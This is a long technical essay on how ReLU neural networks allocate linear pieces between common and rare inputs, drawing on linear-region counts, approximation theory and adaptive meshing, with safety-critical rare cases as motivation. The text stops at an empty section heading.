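# How Neural Networks Distribute Capacity Across Inputs and What Rare Inputs Get

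## The question and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a mathematical function whose shape depends on a set of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers from examples, usually by reducing the function's average error across those examples. The network has finitely many of these numbers, so it can match only so much detail in its target, and common inputs count more heavily in the average than rare ones. This suggests that a trained network will match its target closely on common inputs and only roughly on rare ones. That would matter most when a mistake on a rare input is dangerous, as with an uncommon disease or a message from someone in crisis.

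Suppose a network's inputs are numbers between 0 and 2, with 99.99% of them between 0 and 1 and 0.01% between 1 and 2, spread evenly within each half. The target, the curve the network should reproduce, is x², which bends by the same amount in both halves because its slope rises at a constant rate. The network can only join straight segments end to end, and it has a fixed number of them, say 70. How should it divide the 70 segments between the two halves?

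The curve bends equally in both halves, but inputs in the first half are ten thousand times as common. The average squared error is lowest when about 60 of the 70 go to the first half and 10 to the second. Splitting them evenly or putting nearly all 70 in the first half gives a higher error. A real network may or may not end up near the 60 to 10 split.

### How a ReLU network bends

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) describes networks built from neurons, or units. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed activation function to the result. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

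The most important activation function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit). It computes max(0, a), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its graph is flat up to zero, where it has a corner, and then rises in a straight line. In *Best free knot linear spline approximation and its application to neural networks*, Pham, Peiris and Sukhorukova (2024) work out where the corner falls when the network has a single input x. A unit with weight w and bias b outputs max(0, wx + b), which has one corner, at x = −b/w, and is zero on one side of it and a sloping line on the other.

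The network has a layer of such units, called the hidden layer, and its output is a weighted sum of their outputs. A sum of straight lines is a straight line, so the network's output can change slope only where one of the units has its corner. These points are called kinks (also knots or breakpoints). A network with twelve hidden units has at most twelve kinks, and fewer if two coincide or one falls outside the range of inputs. The function is straight between kinks, which is what "piecewise linear" means.

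It works in the other direction too. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a formula that builds any connected chain of n straight pieces out of ReLUs:

f(x) = y₁ + m₁(x − x₁) + Σ (mₖ − mₖ₋₁) · ReLU(x − xₖ), summed over k = 2 to n

Here (x₁, y₁) is a point on the first piece, mₖ is the slope of piece k, and x₂ to xₙ are the kinks. The formula starts with the line along the first piece and adds the change in slope at each kink. For example, x + 2·ReLU(x − 1) has slope 1 up to x = 1 and slope 3 afterwards. Choosing the weights of a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer therefore amounts to choosing where the kinks go and how sharp each one is.

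The same idea applies to networks with more inputs. An image of 784 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes how each unit in the first layer cuts this space in two along a flat boundary, and how later layers cut the resulting pieces again. The final pieces are the linear regions, and on each of them the network computes a single linear function. The function can change quickly near an input surrounded by many small regions. Hanin and Rolnick therefore use the density of regions as a proxy for how complex the function is locally. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) turns this idea into a formal measure, called local complexity, taken near a given dataset.

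Most current language models use smooth relatives of the ReLU instead of the plain ReLU. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) notes that smooth units such as GELU and SiLU are standard in Transformers, the architecture behind those models. A smooth unit bends over a short stretch instead of at a point, so there is no exact number of kinks to count. Most of the theory is about ReLU networks because their kinks can be counted.

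### What training lowers

The input density, written p(x), is how often inputs near x occur. In the example it is 0.9999 on the first half and 0.0001 on the second. A loss is a number for how wrong the output is on one input, very often the square of the error. The average loss weights each input's loss by the density, and for the example it comes to

0.9999 × (mean squared error on the first half) + 0.0001 × (mean squared error on the second half).

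In practice nobody knows p(x), so training uses the plain average over a set of examples, where common inputs count for more because they appear more often. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change to the parameters that would lower the loss fastest. Pham and colleagues study a different loss, the largest error anywhere on the interval, which doesn't depend on how often an input occurs.

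### Rare, unseen and safety-critical inputs

An input is rare when the density around it is low, unseen when the training set contains nothing like it, and safety-critical when an error on it would cause serious harm. People often confuse these three properties.

Whether a rare input is also unseen depends on how much data there is. A training set of 1,000 examples has about a 90% chance of containing nothing from the second half of the interval. A set of ten million would contain about a thousand examples from it, at the same density. An unseen input can also be common in the world. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) considers a model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images with no bad weather. Fog is unseen for that model, though every driver meets it sooner or later. The paper defines a corner case as an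 input whose density in the training data is close to zero, so fog stops being one once the training set includes foggy images. Earlier definitions were based on what people find difficult. One list therefore counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some commercial driving systems operate only in traffic jams.

Rarity is also different from danger, and many rare inputs are harmless. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored driving clips from 1 to 10 and reserved scores of 3 and 4 for clips with something mildly unusual in view that changed neither the car's behaviour nor its margin of safety. Other rare scenes do worry engineers. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs at the robotaxi company Waymo for hard, unusual situations, and kept about 0.03% of the material after human review. Their dataset includes a flock of birds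 and a falling scooter.

Safety-critical inputs can be common or rare. In *The Average Patient Fallacy*, Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025) write that "prevalence is a poor proxy for importance", and they compare two heart conditions. A heart attack caused by a blocked artery is dangerous and is one of the dominant patterns in the records medical models learn from. Giant cell myocarditis, a very rare inflammation of the heart, can look much the same on arrival but needs different treatment within minutes. If models do handle rare inputs crudely, the patient with myocarditis is the one at risk.

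Rare inputs can also be numerous. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of messages are about healthcare, and that these number in the billions each week. At that volume, 0.05% of all messages would be millions a week.

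### The argument in five premises

The worry about rare inputs is an argument with several steps, and they can fail separately.

1. Capacity is limited. The network has too few pieces to follow its target closely everywhere.
2. Average loss favours common inputs. The lowest average comes from spending more of the pieces on them.
3. Training finds the allocation that average loss favours.
4. Thin allocation means crude behaviour. Where the pieces are few, the errors are large.
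5. Average test scores hide the result.

If all five hold, a network can behave crudely on rare inputs, some of them safety-critical, and still look good on paper.

**Premise 1.** Any finite network has finitely many kinks, but the argument needs that limit to bind. The premise is false for a network with enough pieces to cover the rare stretch as well. Depth makes such a network more plausible. Hanin and Rolnick describe a known construction in which 3n + 4 units produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth, so 64 units give more than a million. But a little noise in the weights destroys the pattern, and in the networks they trained, the number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of units. Whether the premise holds also depends on what capacity means. It can mean parameters, stored bits or feature dimensions as well as linear regions, and one of these may run short while another does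 not.

**Premise 2.** This premise fails most simply if the trainer minimises something other than the plain average. Azhir and colleagues propose a loss that weights each case by its clinical importance, and a worst-case loss ignores frequency. But even the plain average may favour common inputs less than it appears to. Azhir and colleagues argue that if rare cases make up a share π of the data, their contribution to the gradient is at most π/(1 − π) times that of the common cases, which is about one part in ten thousand in the two-stretch example. That holds if a rare case's gradient is no larger than a common one's. Under squared error, the gradient grows with the error, so a badly fitted rare case has a larger gradient than a well-fitted common case. At a minimum of the average loss, the two contributions cancel, so they must be equal in size. The premise therefore needs an argument about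 where the minimum lies, which the share of rare cases alone does not determine.

**Premise 3** concerns gradient descent, which follows the local slope of the loss and so may not reach the best allocation from where it starts. Pham and colleagues point out that fitting a chain of straight pieces is a convex problem when the kinks are fixed, so it has no local minimum worse than the best solution. That guarantee is lost once the kinks can move. Rocha and colleagues compared 24 small trained networks with the best possible chain of the same number of pieces, and the largest error of the trained networks was between 1.3 and 14.9 times as high. We can't tell from their comparison which inputs lose out when training falls short. The kinks might concentrate in the common stretch even more than is best for the average loss. Or they might mostly stay where the random starting values put them, in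 which case the rare stretch could end up with more than its share.

**Premise 4.** Between two kinks a distance h apart, a straight piece through the target's values at both ends misses the target by at most h²/8 times the target's largest second derivative (the rate at which its slope changes). A piece ten times as long can therefore miss by a hundred times as much. The error also depends on where the kinks are placed. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with networks of twelve hidden units, increasing the number of evenly spaced examples from 5 to 150. The number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, so most of the gain came from better placement. A stretch with little data could have larger errors both because it has fewer kinks and because they are badly placed.

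A network would still fit the rare stretch well if the target needed no extra pieces there. The function |x| has one kink, at zero, and a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero reproduces it far outside that interval with essentially no error. But Rocha and colleagues note that a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth does not produce the other forty-seven. The two-stretch example assumes that the target bends as much in the rare half as in the common one, and its conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. A crude fit may also do no harm. For example, a rough estimate of the distance to a flock of birds may be good enough to make a car brake.

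**Premise 5.** A squared error of 1 at every point of the rare half adds only 0.0001 to the average, which few people would notice. Often the test will not contain the rare half at all. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability that a kind of input with share ε is missing from m test cases and then turns up at least once in N cases of real use:

(1 − ε)ᵐ · [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

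With ε = 0.0001, a thousand test cases and a million uses, this is about 90%, and users would meet the untested inputs about a hundred times. The premise fails when testers search for rare inputs and score them separately. Xu and colleagues built their driving dataset because existing benchmarks consisted mostly of ordinary driving. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI measures ordinary use and also runs a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. An updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

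## What a network's capacity can mean

Testing the first premise, that capacity is limited, means choosing a measure of capacity.

### Four measures

The simplest measure of a network's capacity is its number of parameters (weights and biases), which limits how many independent adjustments training can make. Another measure is the number of linear regions, or straight pieces, in the function those parameters produce.

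Stored information is the amount of information about the training examples, in bits, that someone could recover from the trained network. If a coin toss decides whether each picture gets the label "yes" or "no", memorising the labels takes one bit per picture, because no rule predicts them. Labels that follow a rule take only as many bits as the rule itself.

Capacity can mean feature dimensions, the dimensions a layer inside the network uses to represent features. A layer of 100 units turns each input into a list of 100 numbers, which is a point in 100-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input, such as the language of a sentence, that the network represents as a direction in that space. At most 100 directions can be at right angles to one another, so if the layer represents more than 100 features, some of their directions have to overlap.

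*Capacity allocation analysis of neural networks* (Donier, 2019) divides a linear model's capacity exactly among directions. Suppose a model has one free parameter and two coefficients to get right. If the parameter fixes only the first coefficient, the first gets a capacity of 1 and the second gets 0. If it fixes only their sum, each gets ½. The shares always add up to the number of free parameters. One of Donier's motives was music generation, where a model may use its capacity on the last few moments of sound and leave little for the more distant past. Recent and distant sound are both parts of every input, so the method doesn't show whether rare pieces of music get less capacity than common ones.

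Two small networks show how the measures can disagree. Both take one number between 0 and 1 and return one number. The first has one hidden layer of 12 units, and the second has two hidden layers of 4 units each.

| Measure | One layer of 12 | Two layers of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 37 | 33 |
| Greatest possible number of linear regions | 13 | at least 16 |
| Upper limit on stored bits, at 16 bits per parameter | 592 | 528 |
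| Dimensions in the widest layer | 12 | 4 |

The deeper network is smaller on every measure except linear regions. It gets its 16 regions by folding, a construction that *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) illustrates with layers of four units. The first layer produces a zigzag of four straight segments that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, twice. The second layer applies the same zigzag to the first layer's output, so the whole zigzag repeats within each original segment. A third layer of four units would give 64 regions with only 53 parameters in total.

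But the network's 53 parameters can't set those 64 pieces independently. A chain of 64 unrelated pieces has 64 slopes, 63 kink positions and a starting height, or 128 numbers to choose. The network's pieces are copies of one another, which suits a target with a repeating pattern but is much less useful for one with 64 unrelated details. Counting regions alone therefore overstates what a deep network can fit.

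### The most regions and the usual number

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, extend the folding argument to any number of inputs. With d inputs and L hidden layers of n units each, where n is at least d, the greatest possible number of linear regions grows at least as fast as

(n/d)^((L−1)d) · n^d

The number of layers is in the exponent, so each additional layer multiplies the count by (n/d)^d. If the same Ln units are all in one hidden layer, the maximum grows only as (Ln)^d.

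The usual number is far smaller. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, consider networks with random weights and biases. They prove that the expected number of regions per unit volume of input space is at most

(T·N)^d / d!

Here N is the total number of units, which must be at least d. T is a constant that depends on how steeply the units respond to the input and how tightly their biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula. (Strictly, they count regions in which the same units are switched on, and there are always at least as many of these as linear regions.)

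Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2024), in *On the number of regions of piecewise linear neural networks*, reach a similar result for many kinds of piecewise linear activation. They count the kinks that a point meets as it moves along a path through input space. For random weights, the expected number per unit length is at most

D · λ · W · L

where W is the width of the layers, L is the depth and λ limits the density of kinks from a single unit. D is 1 unless the layers stretch distances, in which case it is larger.

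The two kinds of count differ greatly even for a small network. With two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, the exact version of Montúfar's bound guarantees that some setting of the weights gives at least 34.7 million regions. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for the same network with random weights is 96²/2, or 4,608.

The reason is that layers can stretch paths. The first layer turns a path through input space into a new path, and the second layer adds kinks in proportion to the new path's length. In the folding network, each layer makes the path four times as long, so each layer can add four times as many kinks as the one before. Ordinary starting weights keep lengths roughly the same, so each layer adds about as many kinks as the last. In Goujon and colleagues' formula for layers that all stretch by the same factor, ten layers allow 1,023λW kinks per unit length with a factor of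 2, and 10λW without stretching.

Training could in principle discover the folding trick when a task requires it. Hanin and Rolnick tried to induce this by training the 96-unit network on random points in the plane with random yes-or-no labels, which it could fit only with a very jagged function. The number of regions rose as the network memorised more, but never beyond a small multiple of its starting value. In the hardest version, training failed altogether. They suggest insufficient capacity as a possible reason, but "capacity" could equally mean the number of bits the network can store or the number of regions it can form, since each random label takes one bit to store.

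This gap limits how many pieces a network has in practice. Doubling the number of pieces along a line takes about twice as many units. If training could reach the maximum, a few extra layers would supply enough pieces for every stretch of rare inputs.

A network with a limited number of linear regions can still have more than the target needs. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner, 2025) proposes comparing the expected number of regions, or pieces, with the smallest number needed to fit the target within a chosen error. For the curve x² between 0 and 2, 23 pieces are enough to keep the error below 0.001 everywhere. The network with 70 pieces has about three times as many, so its limit matters only if the error must be much smaller.

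The total number of regions also stops being a useful measure of limited capacity when there are many input dimensions. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 784 pixels. A single hidden layer of 192 units with random weights divides that space into 2¹⁹² regions, because with more input dimensions than units, every combination of units being on or off occurs somewhere. Nearly all of these regions contain nothing that looks like a digit. Counting regions along a line or within a plane is more informative, because the number of units limits how many regions the line or plane can cross.

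### Where the kinks start out

Kogan and colleagues also calculate the expected number of regions for networks with one input and random starting weights. As the width of every layer grows to infinity, this is the number of hidden units plus one, apart from an error that becomes negligible relative to the total. Each unit contributes one kink on average, whichever layer it is in.

They derive where these kinks fall as well. If the biases have standard deviation s, a unit in layer ℓ produces kinks near x with density

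(1/π) · √(2ℓ) · s / (2x² + ℓs²)

This density is highest at zero and falls off on both sides, and half the kinks lie within s√(ℓ/2) of zero. The kink density does not depend on the input density p(x), since training has not begun.

In the two-stretch example, where almost all inputs lie between 0 and 1, a first layer with s = 1 puts about 30% of its kinks in the common half and 9% in the rare half. The rest fall outside the range of inputs. With s = 0.001, the setting in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, about 50% fall in the common half, nearly all of them very close to zero, and about 0.01% fall in the rare half. Goujon and colleagues point out that narrowing the spread of the biases may raise the density of kinks in some places but inevitably lowers it elsewhere. So a rare stretch can start with very few kinks merely because of how the starting values were chosen.

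### Measuring complexity near one input

Local complexity is the density of kinks near an input x. In a fixed network each kink has an exact position, so the density at a single point is either zero or infinite. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* avoids this by adding a little random noise to the biases, which spreads each kink over a short distance. It then takes the average amount of kink inside a small ball around x, divides by the ball's volume and lets the ball shrink. The result is the expected number of kinks per unit length for a one-dimensional input, and the expected length of kink lines per unit area for a two-dimensional input.

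The paper then averages this density over p(x) to give one number for the whole network. Rare inputs have little effect on that average, just as on the average loss, so studying a rare input requires looking at the density at that input.

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, use a quicker estimate that works on image networks:

1. Choose an input x, a small radius r and a number of random directions at right angles to one another. Move a distance r from x both ways along each direction. The points reached are the corners of a small neighbourhood.
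2. Feed the corners into the first layer and compute each unit's weighted sum plus bias, before the ReLU. If the result is positive at some corners and negative at others, the unit's kink cuts through the neighbourhood. Count the units for which this happens.
3. Pass the corners through the layer, treat the results as the corners of a new neighbourhood, and count again in the next layer.
4. Repeat for the remaining layers.

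In their experiments on image networks they use 25 directions around each of 1,024 inputs.

The count is exact in the first layer, because a linear function that changes sign inside the neighbourhood must have different signs at two of its corners. In later layers the count can miss kinks, because the earlier layers have bent the neighbourhood and a unit can switch on and off again between the corners while keeping the same sign at all of them. A change of sign between corners always means a real crossing, so the count never includes false kinks.

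Humayun and colleagues measured how much the layers distort neighbourhoods in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The distortion grew almost exponentially with depth for larger neighbourhoods but stayed low for a radius of 0.014 or less. A small radius is therefore safer, but the method has other limitations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so 25 random directions sample only a small part of the space around it. The method also counts units whose output later layers discard, whereas the noise-based definition excludes them.

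### Many kinks can make little difference

In a count of linear regions, a kink where the slope changes from 1 to 1.01 counts as much as one where it changes from 1 to 5. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested whether this matters in trained networks. They also measured absolute deviation, which is the total amount by which the network's output along a path differs from a straight line between its outputs at the two ends. A hundred tiny kinks that nearly cancel give a deviation close to zero.

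The researchers trained two kinds of image network, VGG8 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They followed 1,024 closed paths, each made by shifting one training image around a small circle. The two measures of nonlinearity ranked the paths very differently. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from −0.15 to 0.27.

Wrong labels make the disagreement between the two measures clearer, because a network's function has to bend more to fit them. When Gamba and colleagues made a fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels noisy, absolute deviation rose along every path in both networks, but the density of regions rose along 95% of the paths in ResNet18 and none in VGG8.

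They also trained ResNet18s of increasing width on data with the same share of noisy labels. Density kept rising with width. Absolute deviation rose only until the network was just large enough to fit every training label, and then fell. The largest networks had the most regions, but the functions they computed in neighbouring regions were more similar.

This weakens any argument about rare inputs that relies only on counting kinks. A network can fit well near a rare input with only a few kinks there, if they are sharp and in the right places. It can also have many kinks there and still compute an almost straight function that misses the target.

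### Smooth activations and transformers

Some of these tools still work for networks with smooth activations. Humayun and colleagues apply their sign count to the GELU layers of a transformer trained on modular addition. A GELU bends most sharply around zero, so a sign change still identifies a unit that bends near the input. Absolute deviation applies more directly because it compares outputs with a straight line and doesn't depend on where the kinks are.

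Attention, the step in a transformer that combines information from different words, adds a further difficulty. The network computes a query for each word, scores it against a key from every available word, and uses the scores to set how much each word contributes. In the usual version, these contributions vary smoothly with the input, so the transformer has no exact linear regions, even if all its other units are ReLUs.

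Theorists often simplify the attention step so that only the keys with the highest score contribute. For such transformers, *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) separates cases first by which keys score highest and then by which ReLUs are on, and multiplies the two counts to get an upper limit on the number of cases. These cases divide up the possible parameter settings for a given set of inputs. Counting them helps to work out how many examples learning requires, but it does not show where in input space the network bends.

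*Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) uses tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics suited to piecewise linear functions, to measure the greatest complexity a transformer's components can reach. It leaves out training and the smooth effects of normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network. This maximum may not predict the complexity of a trained transformer, since in ordinary ReLU networks the maximum was a very poor guide to what training produced.

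Regions are also harder to apply to a language model than parameters, stored bits or feature dimensions. A network can process any point in the space that represents words, but most points near a given sentence correspond to no text, so bends at those points may never affect a user. The other measures don't have this problem.

### One kink crosses the whole input space

Dividing 70 segments between two halves of an interval treats capacity like cells in a simulation mesh. An engineer simulating the air around a wing can use small cells along its edge and large ones elsewhere, and each small cell affects only its own patch. When a network has one input, its kinks look much like these cells, because each kink is a single point.

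With two inputs, the kink of a first-layer unit is the line w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0, which runs across the entire plane. With 784 inputs, it is a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space. Ten lines in a plane, with no two parallel and no three meeting at a point, make 56 regions. The engineer could put 56 mesh cells in one corner and leave the rest of the plane undivided. Even if the ten lines all crossed one another in that corner, they would extend beyond it and cut the rest of the plane into 20 unbounded pieces.

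A network with one hidden layer can't confine a kink to the place where it is useful. The slope changes by the same amount all along a unit's line, and another unit could cancel the change only if its kink lay on the same line, in which case it would cancel it everywhere. A kink that training places to fit common inputs therefore also bends the function for any rare inputs along that line. For example, a kink at a certain brightness helps with both common and rare street scenes if brightness matters in the same way for both, but it puts a bend in the wrong place for the rare scenes if brightness matters differently for them.

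Deeper networks can confine their kinks to some extent. Hanin and Rolnick describe the boundary of a later unit as a bent hyperplane, which can change direction only where it meets the boundary of an earlier unit. Consider the function

max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|)

Its graph is a pyramid on a diamond-shaped base, and the function is zero outside the diamond. Four units in the first layer can compute the two absolute values, and one unit in the second layer combines them. The first-layer kinks run along the full lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, but they don't affect the output outside the diamond, because the second-layer unit is off there. This one local detail uses five units, although a sixth unit in the second layer could reuse the four first-layer units to make another shape.

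A network can therefore use the same kinks to fit both common and rare inputs, rather than simply dividing a fixed number of kinks between them. If the kinks needed for the common inputs also suit the rare ones, the network can fit both closely without using extra units for the rare inputs.

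## Where the best approximation puts its pieces

According to the second premise, putting more of the pieces on common inputs gives the lowest average loss. Mathematicians studied how many more to put there long before modern neural networks. They assume that the target is fully known and the number of pieces is fixed, and they look for the best places to put the pieces. Their answer is a benchmark that training may or may not reach.

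### Fixed and free knots

Approximation theorists usually call a kink a knot. Fixed knots are placed without reference to the target, usually evenly spaced, and only the heights of the pieces are fitted to it. With free knots, only the number is fixed, and the positions can also depend on the target.

DeVore (1998), in *Nonlinear approximation*, illustrates the difference by approximating the square root of x between 0 and 1 with flat steps instead of sloping pieces. The curve rises steeply near zero and slowly after that. With six steps of equal width, the first step covers heights from 0 to 0.41, so its error reaches 0.20. Free knots at 1/36, 4/36, 9/36, 16/36 and 25/36 divide the height into six equal parts and reduce the largest error to 0.083. With 100 steps, the largest error is 0.05 for equal widths and 0.005 for free knots. Halving the error takes four times as many steps with equal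 widths, but only twice as many with free knots.

The free knots do better because every step covers the same rise. This is an example of equidistribution, the rule that in the best placement every piece contributes equally to the total error. If one step had a larger error than the others, shortening it and lengthening its neighbours would lower the maximum error.

The same idea works for sloping and curved pieces, but the exact best knots are hard to find, so de Boor (1973), in *Good approximation by splines with variable knots*, looks for good knots that are easy to compute. For straight pieces, his rule keeps the largest error small by giving every piece the same integral of √|f''|, where f'' is the target's second derivative. This puts knots closer together where the curve bends sharply.

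De Boor describes a test on an equation whose solution changes abruptly at both ends of an interval. Russell and Shampine had solved it with 47 knots, bunched near the ends by judgement, and their error there was 0.0005. Dodson, who balanced the pieces by a version of de Boor's rule, needed only 19 knots for the same accuracy. With 47 knots, his error near the ends was 0.000002, 250 times smaller than theirs.

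### Refining a mesh by local error

Engineers often can't place knots this way, because their target is the unknown solution of an equation. They start with a coarse mesh and improve it as the solution takes shape. *Adaptive Mesh Refinement Strategies in Isogeometric Analysis* (2016) describes the usual loop:

1. Solve the equation approximately on the current mesh.
2. Estimate the error in each cell.
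3. Mark the cells with the largest estimated errors.
4. Refine the marked cells by splitting them, and return to the first step.

One marking rule selects a fixed share of the cells, such as the 20% with the largest errors. Dörfler marking selects cells from the largest error down until their combined error reaches a chosen share of the total. If a single cell holds most of the error, Dörfler marking may select only that cell. *Quasi-optimal convergence rate of an AFEM for quasi-linear problems* (2010) uses the smallest set that meets Dörfler's condition and splits each of its cells a fixed number of times.

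*Iterative solvers in adaptive FEM* (2024) shows that meeting Dörfler's condition is enough to make the error shrink at a steady rate. Conversely, any refinement that makes the error shrink steadily meets the condition, however the engineer chose the cells.

DeVore analyses a simpler version for flat steps, which halves every interval whose error exceeds a tolerance until none does. Halving gives less freedom than placing knots anywhere, but the number of intervals still grows in inverse proportion to the tolerance, as it does with free knots, provided the target meets a slightly stricter smoothness condition. Binev, Dahmen and DeVore proved in 2004 that a full refinement loop, with an added step that merges unneeded cells, can reach the best possible rate for a standard equation in two dimensions.

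None of these methods requires data on how often an input occurs. An adaptive mesh can refine by local error alone, putting small cells in a small eddy behind a wing because the airflow there is hard to approximate. In the two-stretch example, the target x² bends equally everywhere, so refining by local error would split both halves equally, giving each 32 of 64 pieces.

### Weighting the error by frequency

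Average loss weights each error by the input density p(x), which changes the best placement of the pieces. The calculation assumes that the pieces are short enough for p and f'' to be nearly constant along each one.

**The error of one piece.** Take a straight piece of length h that meets the target at both ends. At a point between the ends a and b, it misses by about ½f''·(x − a)(b − x). The square of this, added up along the piece, is f''²h⁵/120. A line that doesn't have to meet the target at the ends can reduce this to f''²h⁵/720, but the dependence on h is the same. Weighting by frequency gives a contribution of

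p f''² h⁵ / 120.

**The total error.** Let n(x) be the number of pieces per unit length near x, so that h = 1/n. The average squared error is then

(1/120) · ∫ p f''² / n⁴ dx,

and the integral of n is the total number of pieces, N.

**The best density.** At the best placement, moving a piece from one place to another can't lower the total, so one extra piece must be worth the same everywhere. The value of an extra piece is proportional to p f''²/n⁵. Setting this equal to a constant gives

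n ∝ (p f''²)^(1/5).

The contribution of each piece, p f''²h⁵/120, is then also the same everywhere. This is equidistribution again, with the density included.

**The local error.** The root-mean-square (RMS) error near x is proportional to |f''|h². Substituting the best h gives

RMS error ∝ |f''|^(1/5) · p^(−2/5).

Where the target bends equally, the error therefore grows as the density falls, to the power 2/5.

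The formula agrees with known results when the density p is constant. *Equidistribution-based training of Free Knot Splines and ReLU Neural Networks* (Appella, Arridge and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound for the best straight-piece approximation that depends on the integral of |f''|^(2/5), which is (p f''²)^(1/5) with the constant p dropped. De Boor quotes a theorem by Burchard with the same exponent.

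In the two-stretch example, the common half has about 10,000 times the density of the rare half. The fifth root of 10,000 is 6.3, so the common half should get 6.3 times as many pieces. With 73 pieces instead of 70, the split is almost exactly 63 and 10. Pieces in the rare half are 6.3 times as long, and the error grows with the square of the length, so the RMS error there is about 40 times as large.

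The table compares this split with some others, for pieces that meet the curve at their ends, with a kink at x = 1.

| Pieces in common and rare half | RMS error, common half | RMS error, rare half | Average squared error, relative to the best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 63 and 10 | 0.000046 | 0.0018 | 1 |
| 37 and 36 | 0.00013 | 0.00014 | 7.3 |
| 72 and 1 | 0.000035 | 0.18 | about 1,360 |
| 58 and 15 | 0.000054 | 0.00081 | 1.23 |
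| 66 and 7 | 0.000042 | 0.0037 | 1.28 |

An even mesh makes the error in the rare half about 13 times smaller and the error in the common half about three times larger. Because nearly all inputs are in the common half, the average squared error becomes seven times as high.

The best split still gives rare inputs far more pieces than their frequency suggests. The rare half has 0.01% of the inputs but gets 14% of the pieces. It also accounts for 14% of the remaining loss, since all pieces contribute equally. A split in proportion to frequency would leave the rare half with a single piece, and the average loss would be much higher. The second premise is therefore true in this example, but only in a mild form.

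The last two rows show that putting anywhere from 7 to 15 pieces in the rare half keeps the average squared error within 30% of its minimum, but the RMS error in the rare half varies by a factor of 4.6 across that range. Training could therefore produce two networks with similar average losses but quite different errors on rare inputs.

An adaptive mesh can follow the same rule if each piece's error is multiplied by the density. The mesh starts with one piece in each half and repeatedly halves whichever piece contributes most to the average squared error. When it reaches 64 pieces in the common half and 8 in the rare half, that error is only about 8% above the lowest possible for 72 pieces.

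#### When the rare stretch bends more

The formula squares curvature, so curvature can outweigh rarity. If the rare half bent 100 times as sharply as the common half, the squared difference in curvature would cancel the factor of 10,000 in frequency, and each half would get the same number of pieces. The rare half would still have 100 times the error, because its pieces would be the same length but the curve would bend 100 times as sharply.

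How well a rare input fares therefore depends both on how often it occurs and on how complicated the right answer is nearby.

#### When data are short instead of pieces

The one-fifth power also appears when there is no limit on pieces but the training examples are noisy. Suppose there are M examples, and random noise with variance σ² disturbs their target values. A piece of length h has about Mph examples to determine its position, so noise adds a squared error of roughly σ²/(Mph). Shorter pieces follow the bends better but have fewer examples each. Balancing the two errors at every point gives

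h⁵ ∝ σ² / (M p f''²).

The best number of pieces per unit length is again proportional to (p f''²)^(1/5), and the RMS error at equal curvature is again proportional to p^(−2/5). So a shortage of data can favour common inputs even when the first premise, limited capacity, is false.

A scientist who designs an experiment can also choose where to take observations. *Asymptotic Integrated Mean Square Error Using Least Squares and Bias Minimizing Splines* minimises the average error with respect to the number of knots, their positions and the observation points. Someone training a network on ordinary records usually has to accept the observations as they come, so p determines both how much an error counts and how many examples there are to prevent it.

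### Networks that can copy the best placement

A network with one hidden layer and enough units can form any chain of straight pieces, including the best one. *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks* (Daubechies, DeVore and colleagues, 2019) proves that deep, narrow networks can do the same.

Their theorem covers any fixed width of at least four units. A deep enough network of that width can produce every chain with n kinks, and for large n this takes at most a constant times n parameters. In the construction, one unit in each layer passes the input forward unchanged, another keeps a running total, and the rest add a few kinks at a time to that total.

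The constant matters in small cases. The best chain for the two-stretch example has 72 kinks. One hidden layer of 73 units can produce it with 220 parameters, while the theorem's construction for layers of 20 units uses four layers and 1,321 parameters.

Deep networks can also beat any freely placed chain with a similar number of parameters, if the target has the right structure. Daubechies and colleagues cite a result by Yarotsky that applies to x². A deep ReLU network can double its number of pieces with each extra layer or so by folding the input repeatedly, and each doubling cuts the error to a quarter. The pieces are all the same length, so the rare half gets as many as the common half.

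The 63 to 10 split is therefore the best that a limited number of separately placed pieces can do, but it isn't a limit on every network with the same number of parameters. For x², a deep network could in principle avoid trading accuracy on one half for accuracy on the other, though training may not find such a solution.

### More input dimensions

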